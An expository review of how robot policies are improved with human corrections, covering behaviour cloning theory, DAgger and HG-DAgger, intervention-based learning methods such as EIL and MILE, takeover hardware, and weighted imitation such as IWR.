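# Improving robot policies with human corrections: weighted imitation learning and human-guided reinforcement learning

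## How robot policies are trained and why they fail in use

A robot policy is a function that maps a robot's observations, such as camera images and joint angles, to actions. Many current policies are robot foundation models, which are large neural networks that developers train on data from many tasks, and often many robots, and then adapt to a particular job. These policies still make mistakes in use. The people supervising the robots correct them by taking over the controls for a few seconds, recording a new demonstration of the task, or marking an attempt as a success or a failure.

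Researchers use this feedback for further training in two main ways. Weighted imitation learning trains the policy to copy recorded actions, giving some more weight than others. Human-guided reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize a reward, a number that scores what happens at each step, while people supply demonstrations, takeovers or judgements. Both methods usually start from a policy trained by plain imitation and are meant to address the way plain imitation fails.

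### A robot that folds shirts

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes a laundry-folding robot from the company Physical Intelligence. The robot has two arms, each with six joints and a simple gripper. Its policy receives images from three cameras (a base camera and one on each wrist), the current positions of the joints and grippers, and an instruction in words. The policy returns target positions for the joints, which the robot follows at 50 per second. The jobs in the experiments take 5 to 15 minutes, so even a 5-minute job requires about 15,000 commands.

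A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and a language instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, and add a part that produces actions. In *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the vision-language model had 3 billion parameters and the added part had 300 million. By November 2026, *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had connected an action network to a vision-language model of 552 billion parameters.

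Most VLAs predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, instead of one command at a time. π0 produced 50 actions at once, or one second of motion at 50 commands per second. The robot often executes only the beginning of a chunk before the policy computes a new one. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the policy of Yu and colleagues predicted 16 actions and the robot carried out eight of them. While a chunk runs, the robot acts on an image that gets older with every step.

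The network can generate the numbers in the chunk as tokens, one after another, as a language model generates text. The developer divides each joint's range into intervals and assigns a token to each interval. The delay grows with the number of values, and Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, identify this as a problem for high-frequency control.

Flow matching avoids this by generating the whole chunk together, starting from random noise. During training, the developer takes a recorded chunk A and a random chunk z of the same size, and mixes them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

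mixed chunk = (1 − τ) z + τ A

The network receives the mixed chunk, the value of τ, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict the direction A − z, which leads from the noise to the recorded motion. The training error is the squared difference between the prediction and that direction. In use there is no recorded chunk, so the network starts from fresh noise, predicts a direction, moves a fraction of the way along it, and repeats. If the noise puts one joint at −0.4 and the right value is 0.8, the direction is 1.2, and four equal steps of 0.3 take the joint through −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.8. Yu and colleagues used four steps, and Black and colleagues used ten.

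The usual argument for flow matching is that a task can have several good solutions. One operator folds the left sleeve first and another the right, and a network that predicts the average of the two motions does neither. With flow matching, different noise can produce different complete motions. How much this matters in practice is less clear. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained policies with diffusion, a close relative of flow matching, and found little sign that the policies switched between distinct solutions.

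Tokens and flow matching can also be used together. In *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), the large vision-language part learns from tokens, while a smaller network produces the motion by flow matching. The model folded a T-shirt on a robot for which it had no laundry data, and did about as well as expert operators did in their first attempts at the task when controlling the same robot.

### Behaviour cloning

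The training data comes mostly from teleoperation, in which a person moves the robot through an input device while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. A recording of the whole task is called a demonstration. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains why demonstrations are hard to collect: each one occupies a real robot and a person, the operator often cannot feel what the gripper is touching, and only a fraction of the recordings is useful. The largest open collection cited in *Parallels Between VLA Model Post-Training and Human Motor Learning* (Xiang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) holds about 2.5 million demonstrations. By comparison, even GPT-2, a language model that long predates today's chatbots, learned from 8 million web pages.

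Behaviour cloning is supervised training on these recordings. For every recorded moment t, the policy π assigns a probability to the action aₜ that the person took, given the observation oₜ and the instruction ℓ. Training minimises

L(π) = − Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ)

where the sum runs over all moments in all demonstrations. If the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 0.5, that moment adds 0.69 to the loss, and at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. For a policy that predicts chunks, the chunk takes the place of the single action. For flow matching, the squared error described above takes the place of the logarithm, because such a network has no simple formula for the probability of an action. As Ai and colleagues note, training then improves an approximate lower bound on the log-probability.

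This loss gives every recorded action the same weight, however skillful or clumsy, and it includes only observations recorded while a person was in control.

### Covariate shift and the classical bounds

Suppose the policy grips a sleeve a little too far in, so that the cloth bunches up. The next camera image shows a crumple that does not appear in the operators' demonstrations, so the policy's next action is a guess, and a bad guess makes the crumple worse. This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy's own actions create is called covariate shift. The resulting growth of small errors into large ones is called compounding error.

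Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the classical account. Let a task last T steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the rate at which the cloned policy departs from the expert's action, measured in the situations the expert encounters. Then the total cost J obeys

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

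and there are problems in which the extra cost really does grow with the square of T.

The T² in the bound comes from counting each mistake together with the later errors it causes. With an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps, the policy would make one mistake per attempt on average if mistakes had no consequences. But if the policy never recovers from its first mistake and gets every later step wrong, a first mistake at step 10 spoils 91 steps, and one at step 90 spoils 11. Adding up the spoiled steps for a mistake at each of the 100 steps, weighted by its 1% chance, gives about 50, or half of T²ε. This is an overcount because only the first mistake in an attempt can have this effect, and the exact expectation is 37 wrong steps. The bound allows T²ε = 100 wrong steps, which is every step, so it guarantees nothing for a task of this length.

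Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to remove the square. It works as follows:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and a first policy learns from the demonstrations.
2. The current policy runs, and the computer records the situations it reaches, including the bad ones. (In the early rounds the expert may choose some of the actions, to keep the runs relevant.)
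3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The new labels join all the earlier data, a new policy learns from the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies obeys

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

up to a constant. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can undo any mistake within a step or so, u is about 1, and the example of 100 steps at 1% gives an extra cost of order 1 where cloning had order 100.

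That comparison overstates DAgger's advantage in two ways. First, some mistakes can't be repaired. A crumpled sleeve takes a few seconds to fix, but a shirt that slides off the table out of reach of both arms ends the attempt. If such mistakes make u grow in proportion to T, DAgger's bound is also quadratic in T. Second, cloning's ε is measured in the tidy situations the expert encounters, while DAgger's is measured in those the successive policies reach, where an error rate of 1% may be much harder to achieve.

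In the original experiments, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, where the expert was a human, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. Step 3 is difficult on a real robot arm because nobody can name the right joint angles 50 times a second for a motion they are not controlling. So robotics groups, including Amin and colleagues, mostly use a variant in which the person takes over the controls.

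### What later theory changes

For more than a decade, the standard argument for involving an expert during training was that a cloned policy's error can grow with the square of the task's length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of this growth came from the earlier method of analysis. The classical proof bounds the error at an average step, then assumes each error can affect the reward for the whole episode. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the cloned policy departs from the expert anywhere in an attempt. The reward it loses is at most that chance multiplied by R, the range of the total reward. They prove that, with the logarithmic loss above, this chance falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, whatever the length of the task. If every step can earn up to 1 point, R is at most T, the number of steps,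 and the bound on lost reward grows linearly with length. If the only reward is a single point for finishing, the bound does not depend on length.

This is consistent with the 100-step example. A policy with an independent 1% chance of error at each step departs from the expert at least once in 63% of attempts, and under the new bound it can still lose most of the reward. The new bound changes the estimate of how many demonstrations are needed to reduce the errors. Under the same assumptions, Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method, including DAgger, can do better in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the gap between the clone and the expert hardly changed as the task got longer. The gap grew in a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences required a more complex policy.

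This result depends on three assumptions. The expert must be deterministic, because error can again grow with the square of the task's length if the expert acts differently in the same situation. The network must use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all do. It must also be able to represent the expert's policy exactly. Foster and colleagues also construct a case in which interaction helps for a reason unrelated to length. Copying a complicated first action takes many demonstrations, while learning to repair a wrong one at the next step takes only a few. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it is close to the intuition behind human corrections.

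These assumptions are doubtful for robots. Joint angles are continuous, and a cloned angle never exactly equals the demonstrated one, so the clone is certain to depart from the expert at some point in the attempt and the bound is useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, much faster than quadratically. This can happen even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself, the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the clone is smooth and simple.

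The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot tell apart using the demonstrations. Each has its own expert, and each expert's reactions would destabilise the other system. A learner that did nothing would leave both systems stable but would imitate the experts poorly. Once it imitates well, it makes one of the systems unstable, and small errors then multiply. The result covers every method that learns from expert data alone, including offline reinforcement learning, so changing the loss function cannot avoid the problem.

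Exponential growth in error can be avoided when the system is stable. The theorem does not cover policies that execute chunks of actions, or policies with the more complicated randomness of diffusion. In a simulation of their difficult case, Simchowitz and colleagues found that single-step cloning drifted badly, a diffusion policy drifted less, and chunks of four or eight actions improved the diffusion policy further. Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path also prevent the exponential growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and more varied data instead of new learning rules because of the impossibility result. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that when the system is unstable, no method can avoid the exponential growth without further interaction.

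Chunks do help on real robots, but apparently not because fewer decisions mean fewer chances to go wrong, which is the usual explanation. Lazzati and colleagues trained policies on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A policy that computed a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old, did as well as chunking or better. They also found that the recorded human action was easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier, presumably because people react with a delay. In other settings, they found that chunking had a second benefit. A network that predicts a chunk learns to predict the same action from many earlier moments, so it behaves somewhat like a group of policies with different delays.

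Human reaction delay also limits where Foster and colleagues' theorem applies. The theorem assumes that the policy can match the demonstrator exactly, but a policy that receives only the current image cannot represent a person reacting to an earlier one. I think that the T² bound is too pessimistic about cloning in general, but that the theorem removing it does not apply to a robot arm copying a person.

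### Reward, return, value and advantage

Reinforcement learning trains a policy using a measure of whether the shirt ends up folded, which behaviour cloning lacks. Amin and colleagues use a deliberately simple reward that subtracts one point for each step. When the attempt ends, a person marks it as a success, which adds nothing, or a failure, which subtracts a large penalty C.

rₜ = −1 at every step before the last; at the last step, 0 for success or −C for failure

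The return from any moment is the sum of all rewards from then until the end. If a robot finishes folding 1,500 steps later, or 30 seconds at 50 steps per second, the return is −1,500. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which here is one that rarely fails and works fast.

The value function V(o) is the expected return from situation o if the policy continues as usual. When success is certain, it is minus the expected number of remaining steps. A risk of failure lowers it. If the failure penalty C is 10,000 and a shirt hanging over the edge of the table has a one-in-five chance of falling out of reach, that risk lowers the value by roughly 2,000.

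The advantage of an action is how much better it is expected to turn out than the policy's average behaviour in the same situation. Amin and colleagues estimate it from what happened over the next N steps:

advantage = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(situation after N steps) − V(situation now)

Suppose the value is −1,500 and the robot executes a chunk of 50 steps, which loses it 50 points. If the chunk lays the sleeve down neatly and the value rises to −1,400, the advantage is −50 − 1,400 + 1,500 = +50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If the gripper drags the sleeve into a heap and the value falls to −1,700, the advantage is −50 − 1,700 + 1,500 = −250. A chunk that makes exactly the usual progress has an advantage of zero.

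These numbers are only as accurate as the value function, which is itself a trained network. In one laundry attempt recorded by Amin and colleagues, the robot's left arm swung up and crumpled a shirt it had already folded. The network gave that stretch a negative advantage, although the attempt later succeeded. Behaviour cloning would have given the stretch the same weight as any other. Their training method, RECAP, uses the estimates to train the policy to prefer actions with higher advantages.

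### Why more demonstrations are not enough

More demonstrations and larger pretrained models both help. In the RoboCasa benchmark, which tests policies in simulated kitchens unlike those in the training data, going from 30 to 100 demonstrations per task raised the success rate of the 552-billion-parameter model of Yu and colleagues from 31% to 55%. The same model reached 96% on LIBERO, compared with 91% for one of the 2-billion-parameter models tested. On LIBERO-PRO, a variant with altered objects and scenes, the two models fell to 45% and 23% without retraining. These drops show that a policy that scores near 100% in familiar conditions can still fail often when the situation differs from its demonstrations. A policy's own mistakes can also create such situations, but LIBERO-PRO does not measure this compounding error directly, because its changes are made to the scene in advance.

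More demonstrations of the usual kind mostly repeat what the data already covers. Skilled operators seldom crumple the shirt, so, as Black and colleagues observed, training only on high-quality data does not teach a policy to recover from mistakes. They instead pretrained on broader, messier data that contains some recoveries, then refined the policy on good demonstrations. Operators can also make mistakes deliberately and record how they fix them, but they have to guess which mistakes a particular policy will make, and a retrained policy will make different ones. Amin and colleagues also point out that a policy that only copies demonstrations can at best perform as well as those demonstrations, and teleoperated robots are often slow.

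The missing data covers situations that a particular policy gets into after some minutes of acting alone, such as a half-gripped sleeve or a slipping collar. These situations depend on the policy's weights, so finding them requires letting it run while someone watches.

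## What a human correction tells the robot

Takeovers, demonstrations, success labels, emergency stops and preferences between attempts each give the robot different information.

In an intervention, a person takes over or stops a robot that was acting on its own. The intervention begins at the step where the person interrupts and ends when the robot gets control back. The actions the person performs in between are the correction. An emergency stop is an intervention without a correction.

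| Feedback | What the person does | What a developer can infer | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | Performs the whole task | What to do in the situations the person reaches | How to repair the policy's own mistakes |
| Takeover with a correction | Controls part of an attempt | What to do from a situation the policy reached, and roughly when it went wrong | Which earlier action caused the trouble |
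| Emergency stop | Halts the robot | When the behaviour became unacceptable | What to do instead |
| Success label | Marks a finished attempt | How good the result was | Which actions were responsible |
| Preference | Picks the better of two attempts | Which is better | Whether either is good enough |

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats demonstrations, comparisons and corrections as choices from a set of options. In a comparison, the person chooses between two motions they have seen. In a demonstration, the person chooses from all the motions the robot could make, without seeing a list. For a physical correction, such as a push on the arm, the developer must first decide which complete motion the push stands for.

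### The team policy and HG-DAgger

While a robot runs under supervision, either the policy or the person determines each action. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, write the combination as a single team policy:

π(a | s) = I(s) π_H(a | s) + (1 − I(s)) π_R(a | s)

Here s is the current situation, π_R is the robot's policy, and π_H is whatever the person would do. The indicator I(s) is 1 while the person has control and 0 otherwise, so each command comes entirely from the person or entirely from the robot's policy. The computer records the person's actions and the moments when control switches between person and robot, so nobody has to write down π_H or I.

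*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) adapts DAgger to this arrangement. In ordinary DAgger, the robot executes the expert's actions only some of the time, or never. A driver whose steering works intermittently feels a lag in the controls and may start to overcorrect, which makes the labels worse. HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) keeps DAgger's cycle of collecting data and retraining but gives the person uninterrupted control for as long as they want it. The policy acts until the person judges that the robot has left the safe region. The person then takes over, brings the robot back to safety and returns control. The computer adds only the person's steps, those with I(s) = 1, to the training data.

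The person decides when to take over, unlike in systems where the robot asks for help. That decision can depend on information the policy doesn't have. If an operator takes over because of a grinding noise and the robot has no microphone, the reason for the correction doesn't appear in the recorded images.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every policy was trained on 10,000 demonstrated actions, then on about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became erratic in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues then tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles and compared the first 5,000 recorded steps of each. HG-DAgger's policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger's had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned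 policy had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers warn that this is too little data for firm conclusions, and they consider the method unsuitable wherever a person cannot recognise danger and react to it quickly.

### Explicit and implicit information

The corrective actions are explicit information, and HG-DAgger trains its policy only on them. The moment of takeover is implicit information, because it suggests that the person disliked what the robot had just done or was about to do. The lack of intervention before the takeover is also implicit information, if the person was watching and satisfied.

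Kelly and colleagues used the moment of takeover only to build a warning signal. Their policy consisted of several networks, and they recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the driver took over. They set a threshold at the average disagreement over the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, runs that started above the threshold had 12 times the collision rate of runs that started below it.

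Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, brought the implicit information into the training of the policy itself. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), assumes that the person has a standard of "good enough" behaviour, stays out while the robot meets it and takes over as soon as it does not. The policy assigns a cost Q(s, a) to each action and picks the cheapest. This is a value function with the sign reversed, so low numbers are good. Each part of an attempt then becomes a constraint, with a threshold B that Spencer and colleagues set to 0:

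- For the robot's steps well before a takeover, Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- For the robot's last steps before a takeover, Q(s, a) > B.
- For the steps under human control, the person's action must cost less than every alternative.

Training penalises each violation in proportion to its size. Suppose the robot drives for 40 steps before a takeover, and the developer marks the last 15 as bad. If the network gives step 10 a cost of 0.3, the penalty is 0.3, because the person accepted that step. If it gives step 35 a cost of −0.2, the penalty is 0.2, because that step is marked bad. For a step the person drove, the network's cost for the person's action is compared with its cost for each lower-cost alternative, and the penalty is the sum of the differences.

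The first two constraints need no corrective actions at all. Spencer and colleagues prove that over enough rounds a policy trained on them comes close to the best its network allows, so in principle an emergency stop button is enough to teach a robot to avoid interventions. Training on corrections alone has no such guarantee. A policy may recover perfectly from the edge of the road and still drive to the edge every time. (HG-DAgger's initial demonstrations supply some of the missing information, since they show a person keeping to the middle.)

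In the test with a human expert, a one-tenth-scale car chose among 64 short planned motions to get around a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger reached collision-free driving after 560 steps, 223 of them under human control. EIL needed 1,120 steps, 311 of them under human control. Plain cloning still collided after 1,680 demonstrated steps. But HG-DAgger's final policy weaved. Its jerkiness, measured by changes in steering angle, was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver. In this test, the implicit information made the driving smoother but did not prevent collisions any sooner.

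EIL needed the least data in simulation, but the simulated expert took over exactly when a cost passed a threshold, as the method assumes people do. When Spencer and colleagues varied that threshold, an expert who took over too readily kept the car from reaching the situations it needed to learn about, and one who almost never took over gave it too little to learn from.

### Modelling the decision to take over

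A fixed standard of "good enough" leaves out the person's expectations and the effort of intervening. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, include both. They give the example of a robot arm moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. A person who expects the arm to hit the jar is more likely to take over if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. If a is the action the person would take, the probability of a takeover is

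P(takeover) = Φ( Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c )

In this formula, Q is the value of an action, so higher is better. E[Q(s, a′)] is the average value of the actions the person expects from the robot, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into the probability that the person takes over. Suppose the person's own action is worth 3 and c is 1. If the jar is glass and the robot's expected action is worth 0, the probability is Φ(2), or 98%. If the jar is plastic and the expected action is worth 2.5, it is Φ(−0.5), or 31%.

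The robot does not have this Q. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q), which makes the difference in value between two actions equal to the difference in their log-probabilities. The policy network can supply those probabilities, so the method needs no reward. A second network, the mental model, estimates what the person expects the robot to do. The two networks train together on two equally weighted losses. One measures how well they predict whether the person took over at each step, and the other is the behaviour cloning loss on the corrections.

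The prediction loss lets the policy learn even when the person does not take over. In that case, training lowers the predicted chance of a takeover, which it can do by making the policy more likely to choose the actions the person expected. When the person does take over, training makes those actions less likely.

MILE trained a real robot arm to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole, reaching 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while the other imitation methods barely improved. It also matched or beat every competing method on four simulated tasks, but the simulated person in those tasks followed MILE's own takeover formula. The study with 10 participants is better evidence for the formula. MILE predicted their takeovers more accurately than either a neural network classifier or always guessing "no takeover".

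More recent data casts doubt on one part of the model. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded 24 training runs in which eight people supervised a simulated arm. They scored the robot's actions using the value functions of separately trained reference policies. Relative to the best available action, the actions just before a takeover scored about as well as those at other times. But people took over when the value had stopped rising or started to fall over the preceding steps, so they seem to react to a lack of progress more than to a single bad action. Korkmaz and Bıyık list as a limitation of MILE that it considers only the current situation, and so cannot represent a person waiting to see whether the robot recovers.

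Teegavarapu and colleagues then built a simulated supervisor whose probability of taking over depends on whether recent progress is above or below a threshold. With this supervisor, six learning methods ranked in the same order as in experiments with real people. The ranking matched less well with a simulated supervisor that reacted to single bad actions. Only four people took part in the human experiments, and the researchers had tuned the progress threshold on human data, so the perfect match is weaker evidence than it seems.

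### Late, inattentive and nervous supervisors

Even an attentive person takes over some time after the robot's mistake. Liu and colleagues observed an average delay of about 2 seconds, or about 15 of their robot's actions. Their system, Sirius, gives those 15 actions no weight in training. The number of actions to discount depends on how often the robot receives commands. On a robot that receives 50 per second, such as the laundry robot, the same 2 seconds cover 100 commands. Spencer and colleagues also marked 15 steps as bad, but they did so because their car planned 15 steps ahead, so its mistakes began about that long before the driver saw a need to act.

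A robot learns something different from a correction when the person intervenes later. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) describe a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the person takes over just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. They also trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data from a simulated expert controlling a humanoid figure. The average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,343 with long ones.

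Late corrections do more harm to a method such as EIL, which treats the absence of a correction as approval. In a simulated highway task with human supervisors, the policy trained with EIL crashed or left the road in every run, compared with 85% of runs for HG-DAgger. At a roundabout, EIL did better, with 30% of its runs ending that way against 36% for HG-DAgger, so the damage depends on the task. A supervisor who is looking at a phone causes the same error, because the recording is identical to one made while a supervisor was watching and satisfied. HG-DAgger does not treat a missing correction as approval, so an inattentive supervisor means it gets fewer useful corrections but no false labels.

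Zhu and colleagues propose asking the supervisor afterwards how late each takeover was, on a scale from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). If a supervisor took over at level 3, that stretch of driving was presumably worse than one that an equally or less tolerant supervisor let pass. Training uses many such comparisons to assign a penalty to each action, and the policy then learns to avoid actions with high penalties even where nobody supplied a correction. On the highway, this reduced the share of runs that ended in a crash or off the road to 34%. With rougher labels, based on the tolerance supervisors were told to aim for, the share was 58%.

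A nervous supervisor makes the opposite mistake and takes over from a robot that was doing fine. The correction is usually still a reasonable action to copy, so HG-DAgger gains a few redundant examples. EIL marks the steps before the takeover as bad, so it learns to avoid good behaviour. MILE could in principle attribute the takeover to the person's low expectations of the robot, but if several people supervise, a single mental model has to average over them, and supervisors differ in when they step in. In interviews for *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a mobile robot said they reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping. Experienced operators said they gave it more time and stepped in when it was inefficient or failing. One participant with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck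 against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself.

A successful correction can also mislead the policy. A person may grasp an object from the left when the policy has been learning to grasp it from the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the policies' final actions scored at least as high as the human corrections in the same situations, although people and policies succeeded about equally often, in 70 to 80% of attempts. They attribute the gap mainly to such differences in strategy. The scores may somewhat underrate the human corrections, because a value function learned from a robot's attempts can undervalue a route the robot seldom takes. Either way, a policy that copies the correction has to learn two strategies, and a success label cannot reveal the problem because the attempt succeeded.

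### The takeover device

The quality of a correction also depends on how the person takes control. Liu and colleagues used a SpaceMouse, a knob that the operator pushes or twists to move the gripper relative to its current position. In *RoboCopilot*, Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025) consider such relative control unintuitive for someone who may have to take over at any moment. The alternative is a leader arm, a small copy of the robot arm that the operator moves and whose joint positions the robot follows. An ordinary leader arm stays where the operator left it while the policy moves the robot, so the two arms are in different positions when the operator needs to step in.

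RoboCopilot, a two-armed mobile robot with motorised leader arms, keeps them matched. While the policy acts, the leader arms follow the robot. When the person takes over, the robot follows the leader arms, and the motors pass back a reduced version of the forces on the robot:

leader torque = αK (θ_robot − θ_leader) + βD (ω_robot − ω_leader)

Here θ is a joint's angle and ω its speed. K acts like a spring that pulls the leader joint towards the robot's, and D damps the motion. The factors α and β determine how much of the robot's resistance the person feels. *HACTS* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares a similar design to the steering wheel of a self-driving car.

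In a task that required carrying a metal beam to a distant bin, a policy trained on 20 ordinary demonstrations succeeded 58% of the time. One trained on 10 demonstrations and 10 attempts with human takeovers succeeded 92% of the time. In a toy kitchen, where the robot had to complete four subtasks in a row, a policy trained on 45 demonstrations never completed all four. One trained on 45 recordings, two-thirds of them with takeovers, completed all four 30% of the time, and a person controlled the robot for only 52% of the recorded steps. These results support collecting corrections, but they don't isolate the effect of the device, because Wu and colleagues did not repeat the tasks with a SpaceMouse. In the beam task, the operators also chose starting positions where the current policy failed.

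A leader arm that copies the robot's joints works only with that type of robot, and its movements usually have a fixed scale. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning*, Yan, Gongye and colleagues match the gripper's position instead of the joints, which lets them change the scale. At a factor of 0.5, a 2-centimetre hand movement moves the gripper 1 centimetre. They tested this on a task that involved placing a disk over a pole with 2 millimetres of clearance. Adding 10 takeover clips to 30 demonstrations gave 75% success, while adding 10 full demonstrations gave 55%. The 10 clips took 175 seconds to record, and the 10 full demonstrations took 280 seconds.

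Operators also slow down for fine adjustments, and a policy that copies their actions becomes slower too. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) addresses this by keeping the operator's path and restoring the policy's own step length. If the operator covers 12 millimetres in six steps and the policy normally moves 4 millimetres per step, the training data covers the same path in three 4-millimetre steps.

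## Weighted imitation with weights set by takeovers

When a robot works under supervision, most of the recorded actions are its own and only a few are human corrections. HG-DAgger adds the corrections to its training data and discards the rest. Plain behaviour cloning trains on the whole recording, but corrections make up so little of it that the policy mostly learns to repeat what it already does. Weighted imitation keeps the whole recording and changes how much each action counts in training. The simplest weights depend only on who was in control and whether a takeover was about to happen, so they need no reward or value function.

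### The weighted cloning objective

The loss is the behaviour cloning loss with a weight w for each recorded moment:

L(π) = − Σ wₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ)

If every weight is 1, training is ordinary behavior cloning. A weight of 2 has the same effect as recording the moment twice, and a weight of 0 removes it from the training data. For a flow-matching policy, each moment's weight multiplies its squared error.

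Takeover-based methods sort the moments into classes, such as demonstrations and corrections, and give every moment in a class the same weight. Let P(c) be the share of the data that belongs to class c, and P\*(c) the share the developer wants it to have. The weight is the target share divided by the actual share:

w(c) = P\*(c) / P(c)

If L(c) is the average unweighted loss within class c, the average weighted loss over the whole dataset is

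Σ P(c) · [P\*(c) / P(c)] · L(c) = Σ P\*(c) · L(c)

where the sums run over the classes. The actual shares cancel. The right-hand side is also the average loss when the computer picks a class with probability P\*(c) and then picks a moment from that class at random. Weighting a class by its target share over its actual share is therefore equivalent, on average, to resampling the data.

Weighting the loss makes training noisier than resampling the data does. Networks learn from small batches, and Liu and colleagues used batches of 16 samples. If 10% of the data are corrections, 19% of randomly drawn batches contain none, and in the others a few corrections count heavily. Resampling so that corrections make up 50% of the samples puts an average of eight in each batch.

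In *Learning to Fold*, Larchenko (2026) used resampling, with weights based on estimated advantages, for a prizewinning entry in a garment-folding competition. Larchenko prefers resampling because the computer rarely spends time loading images with very low weights. But resampling distorts anything else the network learns from the same data. Larchenko's network also predicted whether an attempt would succeed, so training those predictions required a second set of weights to undo the resampling.

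### Bottlenecks and Intervention Weighted Regression

In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) assumed that manipulation tasks contain bottlenecks, stages where only a precise sequence of actions makes progress. A robot can carry a coffee pod towards a machine along many paths, but at the slot a small deviation makes the pod hit the rim. The researchers expected people to take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and return control once it is through. Their corrections would show where the bottlenecks are and how to get past them.

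They also argued for keeping the robot's own actions in the training data. A policy trained without them can behave quite differently after each round and make new mistakes that nobody has corrected. Copying some of the robot's earlier actions keeps the new policy close to the old one and leads it back to situations where corrections are available.

Their mathematical version of this argument treats data collection and training as two halves of one optimisation. Let τ be a complete attempt, R(τ) its return, p(τ) its probability under the policy π, and q(τ) its probability in the dataset. Both halves increase

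J(π, q) = E[ log R(τ) + log p(τ) − log q(τ) ]

where the average is over attempts from the dataset. This is a lower bound on the logarithm of the policy's expected return. The person improves q by taking over, which makes the recorded attempts more successful. The last two terms penalise a dataset that strays far from the policy's own behaviour. Training then holds q fixed and improves the policy, and since only log p(τ) depends on the policy, this step is behaviour cloning on the dataset.

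The derivation assumes that people take over in a way that increases J, which the experiments did not test. It gives a reason to include the robot's actions, but it doesn't determine how much the corrections should count. Mandlekar and colleagues gave each correction a weight of α relative to every other sample and set

α = (number of other samples) / (number of correction samples)

so that corrections make up half of the training. They chose this ratio because it worked well across datasets without tuning. In practice, the computer draws equally many samples from the two groups. The method is called Intervention Weighted Regression, or IWR.

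The experiments took place in simulation. Operators watched a video stream in a web browser and moved the robot with a smartphone. In one task the robot threaded a rod through a ring, and in the other it put a pod into a coffee machine and closed the lid. Each operator first recorded 30 demonstrations. In each of three rounds, they supervised the robot until the new corrections contained about a third as many samples as the original demonstrations. For comparison, they also recorded extra full demonstrations with the same total amount of data as the corrections.

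| Training data | Threading, one operator | Coffee machine, average of three operators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 demonstrations | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| With extra full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| With corrections only (HG-DAgger) | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| With corrections and robot actions, all weighted equally | 74.7% | not tested |
| With corrections and robot actions, half the weight on corrections (IWR) | 87.3% | 87.5% |

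In the threading task, corrections were no better than extra demonstrations until they received half the weight. IWR might also have benefited from better data, since its improved policies collected the later rounds. To check this, Mandlekar and colleagues retrained each method on the others' final datasets. On HG-DAgger's threading data, IWR reached 87%, equal weighting 80% and HG-DAgger 75%, so the weights helped. But on IWR's data, equal weighting reached 86% and IWR 87%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

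These success rates are somewhat optimistic for all methods because each is the best result among several saved versions of the policy. The policies also received the exact positions of the objects instead of camera images, which made the tasks easier than they would be on a real robot.

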